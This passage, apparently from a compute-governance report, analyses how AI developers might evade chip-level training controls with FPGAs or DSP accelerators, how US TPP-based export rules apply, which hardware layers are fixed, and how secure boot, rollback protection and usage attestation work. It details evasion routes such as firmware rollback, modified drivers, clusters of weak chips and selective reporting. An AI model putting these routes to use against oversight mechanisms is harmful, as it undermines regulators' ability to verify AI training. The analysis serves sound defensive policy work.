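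Other work has not gone much further. *FPDeep* (2019) describes how to spread the training of image-recognition networks over a cluster of FPGAs. *NeuronFabric* (2026) proposes an FPGA design that would train a transformer without a host processor, but the researchers have only run a software version with 334,000 parameters and leave the FPGA implementation for later. Researchers who put transformers on FPGAs mostly run trained models. *Recent Developments in Transformer Inference Deployment on FPGA Platforms* (2026) surveys that work.

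FPGA specifications are a better guide than academic papers to what a determined developer could do. Anyone who can buy GPUs has had little reason to attempt a large training run on FPGAs, and a developer trying to evade a control would be unlikely to publish the result.

### How many chips would replace 10,000 GPUs

The table below compares Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, with a large FPGA and a data-centre accelerator based on Qualcomm's Hexagon. The H200's speed and memory bandwidth come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and its price is the $25,000 used earlier for the H100 and H200. The figures for the other two are rounded assumptions, close to the peak ratings of Altera's bigger Agilex 7 chips and Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100.

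| | H200 | Large FPGA | Hexagon-based accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989.5 trillion | 40 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | 0.14 TB/s |
| Chips to match the arithmetic of 10,000 H200s | 10,000 | 247,000 | 49,500 |
| Chips to match their memory bandwidth | 10,000 | 60,000 | 343,000 |
| Price at which the arithmetic costs the same | $25,000 | $1,010 | $5,050 |

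Arithmetic speed usually limits a chip when it multiplies large matrices, while memory bandwidth limits it in steps that do little arithmetic on each value. Training involves both, so the number of chips needed in practice probably lies between the two rows. It also depends on how much of its peak speed each chip reaches in use. An FPGA with a circuit designed for one model may get closer to its peak than a GPU does, but it would have to be far more efficient to make up a 25-fold difference.

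Sudarshan and colleagues collected ratios that allow a rough check. They list die areas of 814 mm² for the H100 and 550 mm² for an Agilex 7. If an FPGA needs 4.4 times the GPU's silicon, matching one H100 would take about 6.5 Agilex chips, and matching 10,000 would take about 65,000. That estimate is likely to be too low, because the H100 uses a 5 nm process and the Agilex a 10 nm one. This suggests that matching 10,000 H100s would take at least tens of thousands of FPGAs.

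At the $6,000 per FPGA assumed in the earlier break-even example, 247,000 FPGAs would cost almost $1.5 billion, compared with $250 million for the GPUs. Under the more favourable estimate of 65,000 FPGAs, the cost would be $390 million. These figures exclude servers, networking and the engineers needed to write training software, little of which exists for FPGAs.

Connecting the chips is another problem. During training, chips must constantly exchange intermediate results and weight updates. An H200 can exchange data with its neighbours at up to 900 GB/s and comes with software for doing so. FPGAs also have fast built-in links, and their owners can design a network to suit the job, but splitting a model across 25 times as many chips makes training depend more on those links. Qualcomm sells its Hexagon-based accelerators for inference, which requires much less communication between chips.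 These accelerators generally communicate through the server's general-purpose bus, which is several times slower than the H200's links.

A developer who switched to FPGAs to escape a control inside the chip would also make the data centre easier to find. Sudarshan and colleagues list 220 W for the Agilex and 350 W for the H100, so 10,000 H100s would draw 3.5 megawatts for the chips alone. The FPGAs replacing them would draw 14 megawatts on the lower estimate and 54 on the higher one. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre at about 10 megawatts.

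The incentive to switch to FPGAs depends on how strict the control is. Nobody would spend several times as much on FPGAs to avoid a meter that raised the price of a GPU by 1%. A government or company that could not get usable GPUs might accept the cost, but it would usually do better with less advanced GPUs or ASICs, such as the Siyuan 590. It would need about 40,000 Siyuan 590s to match 10,000 H100s.

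Developers could more easily move part of the work. Many training runs now include a reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model generates large numbers of answers and the developer's software scores them. Generating the answers is inference, which a developer could run on FPGAs or Hexagon-based accelerators while keeping the GPUs for updating the weights. Xu and colleagues describe similar ways of dividing the work, including one in which FPGAs take over selected operations such as matrix multiplication. A control that counts only computation on GPUs would then miss some of the computation used to develop a model, even if all the weight updates still ran on GPUs.

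### How US export rules deal with the label

A rule that applied only to "GPUs" would encourage sellers to supply other kinds of chips. The main US control on advanced chips mostly avoids this by defining them by performance. It is Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090 on the government's list of controlled goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, rewrote the entry in October 2023 in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

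A note to the entry names GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, vision processors, co-processors and accelerators, field-programmable logic devices (which include FPGAs) and ASICs, among others. The note gives these as examples, so a DSP-derived accelerator would not escape because its seller called it a DSP. What matters is a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length)**

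The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations. In practice, TPP is the chip's advertised peak in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Multiplying by bit length prevents designers from lowering their score by quoting a different precision. For example, a GPU that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP at both precisions.

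Under the 2023 text, 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. This density test makes it harder to get round the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones. A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers some less dense chips, and the rules make allowances for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

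| Chip | Kind | Calculation | TPP | Covered by 3A090.a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | GPU | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | Yes |
| Google TPU v7 | ASIC | 2.3 × an H100's TPP | About 36,400 | Yes |
| Hexagon-based accelerator | DSP-derived | 200 × 16 | 3,200 | If its die is smaller than about 540 mm² |
| Large FPGA | FPGA | 40 × 16 | 640 | No |

The TPU figure relies on Epoch AI's comparison with the H100, which has the same TPP as an H200. The last two rows use the same assumptions as before. The FPGA falls well short, although the note lists its category. The US rules do still use some labels. Another entry, 3A001.a.7, applies specifically to field-programmable logic devices, and some large FPGAs need an export licence under it because of their input and output capacity.

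An FPGA's TPP is also harder to determine than a GPU's, because a GPU has a fixed number of arithmetic units, while an FPGA's peak rate depends on the circuit its owner loads. Counting only the DSP blocks leaves out any multipliers the owner makes from lookup tables. A similar problem arose in the original 2022 version of 3A090 with the speed of the links between chips. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s, so a seller could not avoid it just by shipping a chip with a slower setting.

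BIS and the White House continued to rely on TPP throughout 2026, both to loosen export controls and to set a new tariff. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of exports to China and Macau. Applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as the H200, now get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. Exporters must meet several conditions, including having an independent American laboratory test a sample of the chips to confirm their specifications. The new 25% tariff also uses TPP and memory bandwidth. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that one band of the tariff covers products with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth in a set range.

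In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on remote access. A seller now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit also applies to linked data centres that share work. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 TPU v7s. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says the rule controls "advanced GPUs", which is shorthand for the items in 3A090 and related entries that the rule refers to.

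The November rule also affects anyone who commissions a new chip to avoid a control. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers in Israel and other countries outside a set list cannot get "authorized" status and must obtain "approved" status instead.

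3A090 still leaves a gap for large numbers of weak chips. The 247,000 FPGAs in the example would have a combined TPP of about 158 million, 13 times the November limit, but none would reach the 3A090 threshold on its own. The limit on total computing power does not close this gap, because the licence requirement applies only to shipments of covered chips. For now, the expense of building and running such a cluster is a bigger obstacle than 3A090.

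## What can and cannot be changed after a chip is made

The owner of an AI chip can rewrite some of its layers in seconds, but nobody can alter others. A control lasts only as long as the layer that holds it stays unchanged. The layers, from hardest to easiest to change, are the circuits, the boot ROM, the fuses, the signed firmware, and the drivers and other software.

### The layers, from hardest to easiest to change

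**Circuits.** Only the maker can change the circuits, and only in chips it has not yet made. A small correction may need new masks for just a few wiring layers, but a larger one requires redoing much of the layout. Either way, the maker must pay for masks and testing and wait months for the foundry to produce the new chips.

**Boot ROM.** The boot ROM holds the first code a chip runs when it powers on. A processor executes this code like any other program, but the foundry prints its bits as part of the circuit, so a correction also requires new masks. OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips, therefore keeps its boot ROM as simple as possible. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes code that does minimal setup, authenticates the next stage and jumps to it.

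**Fuses.** A fuse is a bit that can be set once and never reset. The maker sets some fuses in the factory, for instance to record a key, and code on the chip may be able to set others later. Setting a fuse costs almost nothing, but each chip has a limited number. Makers of security-sensitive products often use one to close the debug port, which gives engineers access to much of a chip's internal logic. Closing the port also prevents the maker from using it to diagnose a faulty chip, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are FPGAs More Secure Than Processors?*

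Fuses and fixed code can also make a bad choice permanent. Some chips have a fuse that permanently disables a security check. In other chips, the check is optional. Microchip's *Immutable ROM Code Bootloader* describes fixed code that turns on secure boot only if the stored configuration is set to enable it. An auditor would need to confirm both that the ROM contains the code for the check and that the check is active.

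A chip's maker can sign a new version of its firmware at any time, but the owner can't. Each version takes engineering and testing time, and owners then have to install it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a configuration system on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that can change certain settings without a firmware update. One of these settings is confidential computing, a mode that protects data while the GPU works on it. The GPU stores the chosen value and applies it on later boots. A control that depended on such a setting would be no more secure than the restrictions on changing that setting.

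A chip's owner can change its drivers and other software at any time, at no cost beyond its own engineers' work. The Linux documentation covers nova-core, an open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs. An owner could delete a usage limit from a driver like this and recompile it, but the modified driver would still have to supply the GPU with firmware that Nvidia had signed.

### One start-up, step by step

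Secure boot connects the fixed layers to the changeable ones. A good public example is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust from CHIPS Alliance, a consortium for open hardware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* sets out a design for data-centre chips of many kinds, including processors, GPUs, network cards and other accelerators. When a chip with Caliptra starts from cold, it goes through roughly these steps:

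1. **Start.** Caliptra's own small processor begins to run the boot ROM.
2. **Check the keys.** The firmware arrives in a bundle with a list that identifies the maker's public keys. The boot ROM calculates a hash of this list, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the list does. It compares the result with a 384-bit hash in the fuses and stops if they differ.
3. **Check for withdrawn keys.** Other fuses mark keys that the maker no longer wants anyone to use. The boot ROM stops if the bundle relies on one of them.
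4. **Check the signatures.** The boot ROM verifies signatures from both the maker and the chip's owner.
5. **Check the version.** The firmware has a security version number, and the fuses hold a minimum. The boot ROM rejects firmware below the minimum.
6. **Check the contents and hand over.** The boot ROM confirms that each piece of firmware matches a hash covered by the signatures. It then starts the "first mutable code", which is the first program the maker can replace.

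The fuses hold a hash instead of full public keys to save space. One signature method that Caliptra supports has public keys of 2,592 bytes, 54 times the size of the 48-byte hash.

Once the chip has shipped, the maker can't change the code that performs any of these checks. It also can't add a key, because a longer list would have a different hash. For one common type of signature, the list has room for four keys, so the maker can withdraw three and still have one left. It can raise the minimum version but can't lower it. It can replace any of the code that runs after the handover.

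The signature methods are also fixed, which is a risk if mathematicians or quantum computers break one of them. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires two different kinds of signature on every bundle, one of them designed to withstand quantum computers, so a forger would have to defeat both.

The owner's signature lets the owner block firmware it doesn't want, but not run firmware the maker hasn't signed. This makes sense for a cloud company worried about a compromised supplier. For a regulator, it means an owner could refuse an update that tightened a control.

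### Rollback protection

A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the program it covers. In June 2026, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned in *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* that PC start-up programs signed by several vendors were insecure. It told administrators to update the list of programs their machines reject. Until they did, a machine that trusted the vendor's certificate would still accept the flawed program.

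A minimum version number stored in a chip's fuses prevents the owner from going back to firmware older than that version. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* lets a release set a minimum lower than its own version. For example, version 10 might set the minimum at 7, so the owner could still go back to versions 7, 8 or 9 if the new release caused trouble. But if version 10 closed a loophole in a control, the owner could still use the loophole by going back to an earlier version, until a later release raised the minimum to 10.

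Because a fuse can only go from 0 to 1, the chip can't store the minimum as an ordinary binary number. Going from 3 to 4 in binary means changing 011 to 100, which would require resetting two bits. Caliptra's fuses represent the minimum by the number of bits set, so 3 is 00000111 and 4 is 00001111. Each increase uses up one more bit:

**number of possible increases = number of version bits**

In a sample configuration, CHIPS Alliance gives some components eight version bits, each stored three times in case a fuse fails. A maker that raised the minimum allowed version every three months would use up eight bits in two years. Caliptra's main firmware has 128 bits, which would last more than ten years even if the maker raised the minimum every month. After the bits run out, the chip still rejects versions below the last minimum, but the maker can no longer use the minimum to block newer versions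 that turn out to be flawed.

If a release raises the minimum firmware version too far, the only remedy is to publish new firmware with a version number at or above that minimum. To reduce the risk of interference, only code in a boot ROM can set the version fuses, and it does so before any replaceable firmware starts. The minimum stays in place when the chip changes owners.

Rollback protection prevents an owner from returning to an earlier version but does not require the owner to install new ones, which is an important gap for compute governance. If the owner never installs version 10, the higher minimum never takes effect, and version 9 still passes every check at start-up. Nothing in the fuses indicates that a newer version exists. To force an update, a regulator would need another mechanism, such as an operating licence that expires or a requirement to report the current version.

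### The same layers on different platforms

Nvidia's GPUs boot in a similar sequence. On Hopper and Blackwell, a dedicated security processor starts from a boot ROM and authenticates firmware that authenticates the GPU's main system firmware. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the chain is more complicated but also begins in a boot ROM, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. Only the start of each chain is immutable, so Nvidia could change a control in the later firmware by signing a new version.

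According to the Hopper and Blackwell documentation, the driver sends the GPU a public key along with the firmware. Such a key only works as a check if the chip compares it with something the owner can't change, such as Caliptra's hash in the fuses. Otherwise, an owner could sign its own firmware and supply a matching key.

The table shows where the layers usually are on each platform. Individual products vary.

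| Platform | Circuits that do the computing | Start-up check | What the owner can normally change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Fixed | Boot ROM and fuses on the chip | Programs and drivers |
| AI ASIC | Fixed | Usually boot ROM and fuses on the chip | Compiled models and drivers |
| DSP core | Fixed | Usually in the chip around it | Programs, if the device allows it |
| SRAM FPGA | Set at every start | Fixed circuits check the bitstream, if someone has enabled this | The whole configurable circuit, unless locked |
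| Flash FPGA | Set once and kept without power, but rewritable | Varies by product | The whole configurable circuit, unless locked |
| Antifuse FPGA | Fixed once programmed | Not needed for the configuration | Nothing in the circuit |

The rows for GPUs and AI ASICs are almost the same, so a regulator would not make a control much harder to change by putting it in a TPU instead of a GPU. A limit in a GPU's circuits is much harder to change than one in a TPU's firmware.

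A DSP core is often one block in a larger chip, and that chip's boot ROM determines what firmware may run. Qualcomm's Hexagon DSP, for instance, is part of its Snapdragon phone chips, so a control on Hexagon would normally depend on the security of the whole chip.

### FPGAs: three kinds of memory and two kinds of protection

Most FPGAs keep their configuration in SRAM, a type of memory that they have to reload at every start. Flash FPGAs keep theirs when the power is off. The product's manufacturer usually configures flash FPGAs in the factory, which makes it harder for an attacker to change the circuit later, but someone with the right access can still rewrite the configuration.

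An antifuse FPGA is different because nobody can reprogram it. An antifuse starts as a gap between two wires, and programming it creates a permanent connection. Engineers have used these chips in spacecraft, where radiation can corrupt ordinary memory cells. A usage meter in an antifuse FPGA would be as permanent as one in an ASIC. These chips are far too small to train large models, so they would better suit a small device that monitors an accelerator.

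A rewritable FPGA can protect its bitstream in two ways. Encryption keeps the design secret, and the FPGA uses a stored key to decrypt the file as it loads. Authentication lets the FPGA confirm that an authorised party produced the bitstream and that nobody has altered it. A control depends much more on authentication, because an owner can replace the original bitstream without reading it.

Xilinx, an FPGA maker now part of AMD, offered a start-up mode on some UltraScale+ chips that relied on encryption alone. In 2019, researchers found that this mode did not authenticate part of the start-up data, which might let an attacker run unauthorised code. Watson (2021), in *FPGAs*, a review for the security firm NCC Group, reports that Xilinx continued to recommend its stronger start-up mode where possible.

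Even sound authentication protects only against people who don't control the key. FPGA makers offer it mainly so that a company building a product can keep others from copying or altering its design, and that company decides whether to enable it. An AI developer that buys blank FPGAs makes this decision itself, so authentication doesn't restrain it. A government could require FPGA makers to lock the chips to approved bitstreams before sale, but that would remove most of the reason to buy an FPGA.

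### When the fixed part is wrong

A flaw in a circuit or boot ROM lasts as long as the chip. New examples appeared in 2026, all in chips from large companies with experienced security teams.

In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift disclosed a flaw in the start-up security of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, used in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11, and of the related S4 and S5 chips. Someone with physical access to a device can take control of its start-up process. Apple can't fully fix the flaw with an update. The most effective remedy is to move to newer hardware, according to Mascellino (2026), *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. The A14 and later chips are not vulnerable to the same attack.

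Paradigm Shift told Apple about the flaw before publication, according to Republic World's *Researchers Discover 'usbliter8' Exploit That Permanently Affects Millions of Older iPhones*. The "millions" in that title is probably a large understatement. The affected iPhone 11 runs iOS 26, and Apple planned to support it in iOS 27 as well, according to Sims in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*. An earlier boot ROM flaw, published in 2019, affected the A5 to A11 chips. Together, the two flaws affect every iPhone from the 4S to the 11.

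Qualcomm has had a similar problem. The security firm Kaspersky found a boot ROM flaw in seven Qualcomm chip series, which are used in cheap smartphones, modems and industrial equipment. The flaw lets an attacker with physical access take control of the device. Qualcomm confirmed it in its May 2026 security bulletin, but it can't patch chips it has already sold and has promised a fix only in future ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità BootROM nei chip Qualcomm*. The article doesn't include a count of affected devices from either company.

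FPGAs can have the same kind of flaw, because the circuit that decrypts and authenticates the bitstream is fixed, and a new bitstream can't repair it. In 2020, researchers showed that an attacker could read a protected bitstream on Xilinx's 7-series and Virtex-6 FPGAs and also create one that the chip accepted as genuine. Xilinx replied that the attack was about as complex as known attacks on the same chips and did not weaken their security. Watson argues that it is simpler and needs less equipment.

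Exploiting the Apple and Qualcomm flaws requires physical access. This limits the risk to most phone users, but in compute governance the attacker may be the chip's owner, who already has that access. The Apple flaw doesn't directly compromise the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the phone's most sensitive keys. Keeping a control's secrets in a separate part of the chip could similarly limit the damage from a boot ROM flaw, although Paradigm Shift warns that control of the boot ROM may enable wider attacks.

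### How soon flaws appear, and what they would cost

An AI chip might become obsolete before anyone finds its flaws. The iPhone XS went on sale in 2018, almost eight years before Paradigm Shift published its findings. Qualcomm made the affected chips between 2014 and 2019 and learned of the flaw in March 2025, according to iGuides' *Популярные смартфоны Samsung, OnePlus, Xiaomi и Google оказались опасными*. According to Sims, a boot ROM flaw in Microsoft's Xbox One surfaced more than a decade after the console's release and was far harder to exploit than the iPhone flaws. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne expect an AI accelerator to remain useful at the frontier for 2.7–3.9 years after its successor launches.

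These delays are weak grounds for optimism. The 2019 flaw affected the iPhone X, which was then less than two years old. Someone may also have known about a flaw long before it was published. A government that wanted to defeat a control on AI chips would have more money to look for flaws than most independent researchers, and no reason to publish them.

If Nvidia's roughly 4 million H100s and H200s proved flawed, replacing them at $25,000 each would cost around $100 billion, not counting installation. Nobody would spend that much to restore a usage meter, so a regulator would more likely accept that the control had failed on those chips and rely on inspections instead.

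Sharing a standard security block to save money makes this risk larger, because a flaw in its boot ROM could affect chips from every designer that used it. But designers could also share the cost of finding flaws in advance. Two NCC Group consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware (NCC Group, 2023). By 13 October 2023, Caliptra's developers had fixed every reported problem, including one found during retesting. Thirty person-days is a small effort for code that might go into millions of chips and that nobody can correct afterwards.

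Designers can leave some room to repair a boot ROM after the chip is made. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of security weaknesses, lists a boot ROM that cannot be patched as one such weakness. One remedy in its entry, *CWE-1310*, is to reserve fuses for small patches that the boot ROM reads at start-up. MITRE rates this as moderately effective because there is only room for a few short patches. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes the same approach for chips in the factory and chips already in use.

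As MITRE notes, the code that confirms a patch is genuine can never be patched. A flaw in that code would last for the life of the chip. A patchable boot ROM is also not fully immutable, because whoever can authorise patches can alter parts of it.

### What happens without a fixed starting point

Flaws are easier to deal with in firmware that can be updated. Sarvepalli's notice for CERT/CC describes a flaw in the early start-up process of PC motherboards from several manufacturers, which released corrected firmware on different schedules. Owners could repair their machines without buying new ones, but they had to watch for the updates and install them.

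But if the first check can be changed, an attacker can change it. Some Siemens industrial controllers have no immutable root of trust, so someone with physical access could replace the start-up code and run any software, according to GCVE's *CWE-1326*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. Cisco's routers used a rewritable FPGA as the root of trust, and in 2019 researchers showed that an attacker could alter the FPGA and defeat secure boot.

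Microchip's *Immutable Root of Trust (IRT)* states the usual engineering rule that the first boot stage must be immutable, while later stages may be updatable. Each stage checks the next before handing over control. Because no earlier stage checks the first one, everyone has to trust it as it is.

### Which parts of a control to fix

The same division works for a control on AI training. Four parts should be in fixed circuits or boot ROM:

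- **The start-up check**, including the code that verifies signatures and compares versions. Its reference values can be in fuses, which let the maker withdraw a key or raise the minimum version.
- **The basic measurements**, such as a counter for operations in the arithmetic units. A fixed counter is unlikely to become outdated before the chip does, because the arithmetic units are fixed as well.
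- **The means of enforcement**, which is the circuit that stops or slows the chip.
- **The response to missing or invalid rules.** If the chip ran at full speed without the control's firmware, an owner could escape the control by deleting it. In OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*, the boot ROM shuts the chip down when the next stage fails its checks, and a control would need a similar default.

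The rest should be updatable, as in the design CNAS sketches. That includes the size of training run that needs approval and the method for recognising training. The method has to change as developers find new ways to train models. A counter can record how many multiplications a chip has done, but deciding whether they were part of a training run requires more complicated logic, which is more likely to contain mistakes.

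Whether a key can be changed after the chip is made depends on where it is stored. OpenTitan puts some of its public keys in the boot ROM, where nobody can replace them, and a licensing scheme could do the same with a regulator's key. Caliptra uses fuses, so the maker can choose the keys after the foundry has printed the chip and can later withdraw some of them. In both designs, anyone who obtains a valid signing key can install weaker rules without changing the fixed circuits, so who may authorise an update matters as much to the control as anything in the silicon.

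## How a chip can attest to what it is and what it has done

Secure boot keeps unauthorised firmware off a chip, but a regulator outside the data centre can't see which authorised version is running, so it can't tell whether the owner has installed an update. Attestation lets the regulator check this remotely, using a report signed by the chip. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already produce such reports. Usage attestation, a trustworthy report of how much computing a chip has done, would be more useful for overseeing AI training, but it is still mostly a proposal.

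### The protocol, step by step

Attestation relies on a pair of keys. The chip signs its reports with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The protocol usually works like this:

1. **Identity key.** During manufacturing, each chip receives or generates its own private key. The maker signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
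2. **Measurement.** When the chip starts, its boot ROM calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware and records it. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next one.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier, who could be a regulator, a customer or the maker, sends the chip a new random number.
4. **Signed report.** The chip signs the recorded hashes together with the random number and returns them with its certificate.
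5. **Checks.** The verifier goes through the report and certificate as in the table below.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The certificate carries the maker's signature | A program or device posing as a genuine chip |
| The certificate is not on the revocation list | A chip whose key the maker has withdrawn, for example after a leak |
| The report's signature fits the chip's public key | Changes to the report on its way to the verifier |
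| The random number is the one the verifier sent | An old report from before the owner changed the firmware |
| The hashes match published reference values | Modified or outdated firmware |

Chips often combine the hashes into one running value:

**new value = hash of (old value, hash of the next program)**

Changing any program, or the order in which the programs start, changes the final value. Firmware that starts later can add to the value but can't restore an earlier one, because nobody knows how to reverse a good hash function. Modified firmware therefore can't erase the record of its own start.

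A regulator can use the comparison with reference values to find owners who skip updates. If version 10 closes a loophole, the regulator can remove version 9's value from its list of acceptable values, and every chip still running version 9 will fail the comparison. Those chips will keep working, though, unless they also need a licence to run.

### Nvidia's GPUs and other chips

Nvidia describes its attestation process in an introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for its data-centre chips. A program on the server collects the GPU's measurements, signed with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. The program sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware. The Remote Attestation Service then returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

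Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Hopper GPUs can attest to their identity, and that developers have demonstrated a location check that uses this ability on the H100. But Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, which excludes Nvidia's roughly 4 million H100s and H200s.

Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the service that compares them, so a regulator that uses the service has to trust Nvidia at every step. Nvidia also supports offline checks, in which the verifier looks up each chip's public key in a table. For agreements between countries, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can check whether the tables agree.

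A custom ASIC can follow the same protocol if its designer includes a root of trust such as Caliptra. The main difference is who vouches for the chip. If Google certified its own TPUs, the certificate would mostly be the owner's word, so an outside body would have to certify the keys during manufacturing.

On an FPGA, the owner chooses the circuit as well as the firmware, so both need measuring. The chip's fixed circuits have to calculate a hash of the bitstream as it loads and include it in the report, because if the loaded circuit measured itself, its owner could make it return any value. The chip must also take a new measurement whenever the owner rewrites one region of the circuit, or the report will be out of date. A verifier cannot tell from the hash what an unfamiliar circuit does, so it can only recognise circuits that someone has already examined. This would be impractical for an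 AI developer that changes its circuits every week, but it suits a small monitoring device that always runs one published design.

For a DSP core such as Hexagon, the attestation report would come from the surrounding phone chip. It would cover the DSP's program only if the phone chip measured that program along with its start-up firmware.

### What an ordinary report leaves out

Suppose two companies each own 10,000 identical GPUs running the same firmware. One spends a year on weather forecasts and the other trains a frontier model. Their attestation reports would differ only in the chips' identities and the random numbers, because the measurements cover the firmware each chip loads at start-up and not the programs its owner runs afterwards.

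A developer could also report selectively and conceal part of a cluster, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A regulator that receives a thousand valid reports can't tell whether they cover every chip if it doesn't know whether the developer has 1,000 chips or 5,000.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations but relies on developers to supply the figures. A 2023 American order, revoked in January 2025, had the same weakness because it relied on developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

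### Three routes to usage attestation

Signed logs are the quickest option because they work on existing chips. They use a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which a processor isolates a program and its data from other software on the machine. Petrie and Aarne describe the approach of EQTY Lab, a company that aims to produce a credible record of how a model was trained. Hardware keys in the server's processor and GPU sign a temporary key and a record of the software that the machine loads first. The temporary key signs whatever code and data the developer loads later. An auditor with the full log can confirm that it matches the signatures.

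The full log would also reveal much of how the developer trains its models. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to limit this. The developer could keep the log on site, like an aircraft's black box, and hand it over only after an incident. It could share the log after a delay, once the methods in it were less valuable. Or software could check the log and issue a signed certificate that the work complied with the rules.

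In another version, the hardware takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and keeps a hash of each. The developer later has to produce snapshots that match the hashes, together with the code and data that explain how the model got from one to the next. It would be hard to invent a false history that passed this test, but checking a real one could take skilled engineers a long time.

The biggest weakness of signed logs is that nothing forces developers to use them. A developer can log one job and run another outside the protected mode. As of April 2025, Nvidia's protected mode also worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

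A second possibility is to use the counters GPUs already have. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, data transfers and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest of the three on-chip designs Ansari compares, but the weakest against an adversary. Engineers built the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the relevant firmware can access them.

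What the chip counts also matters. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for clock cycles, which are easy to track and difficult to tamper with. But a cycle count measures time rather than work. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second at its peak, but 4 × 10^14 is more realistic for training. If a regulator multiplied the cycles by the peak rate per cycle, a training run of 10^26 operations would look like one of 2.5 × 10^26. Counting the actual operations avoids this error.

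Neither count shows whether a chip was training a model or running one, but software can often distinguish the two from patterns in power, memory and network use. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work.

The third route is the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose. In their most robust design, the interlock, this processor sits on the accelerator's data path, so all data and instructions must pass through it. The processor can then record what enters and leaves without relying on the accelerator to report it. It could also check a developer's rules locally and release only a signed pass or fail, which would protect trade secrets better than sharing a log.

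What happens inside the accelerator is harder to verify. One method is for the developer to declare each operation and for the guarantee processor to repeat a random sample of them. If it repeats a share p of all operations, and n of the declarations are false, then:

**chance of finding at least one false declaration = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to double-check one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would give it about a 0.5% chance of catching any given false declaration. It would then have a 41% chance of catching at least one of 100 false declarations, and a 99.5% chance with 1,000. Hiding a large training run would take far more than 1,000, so checking a small share of operations could be enough to expose it, provided the owner can't predict which ones the processor will check.

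The position of the interlock determines how much data it can read and how much computing power it needs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for the general-purpose connection to the rest of the server, 3% for the fast links between GPUs and 11% for the GPU's memory. An interlock in a replacement network card would have access only to the traffic that leaves the server, although it might also be able to read the GPU's memory directly.

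| Route | What the verifier receives | Main weakness | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | A record of the code and data, or a certificate based on it | The developer can run other work outside the log | Software for existing chips |
| Performance counters | Totals for operations, cycles or data transfers | Firmware can interfere with the readings | Changes to existing firmware, and probably to the chip for stronger security |
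| Guarantee processor | A signed result from a separate processor | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed | New hardware |

Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors where a regulator needs more assurance. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing further research and cites an earlier review that found no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype of their scheme, which infers activity from the chip's power use.

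### Adding up operations across chips

A reliable counter on each chip would still not reveal the size of a training run. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the 10^26 operations in the old American threshold require:

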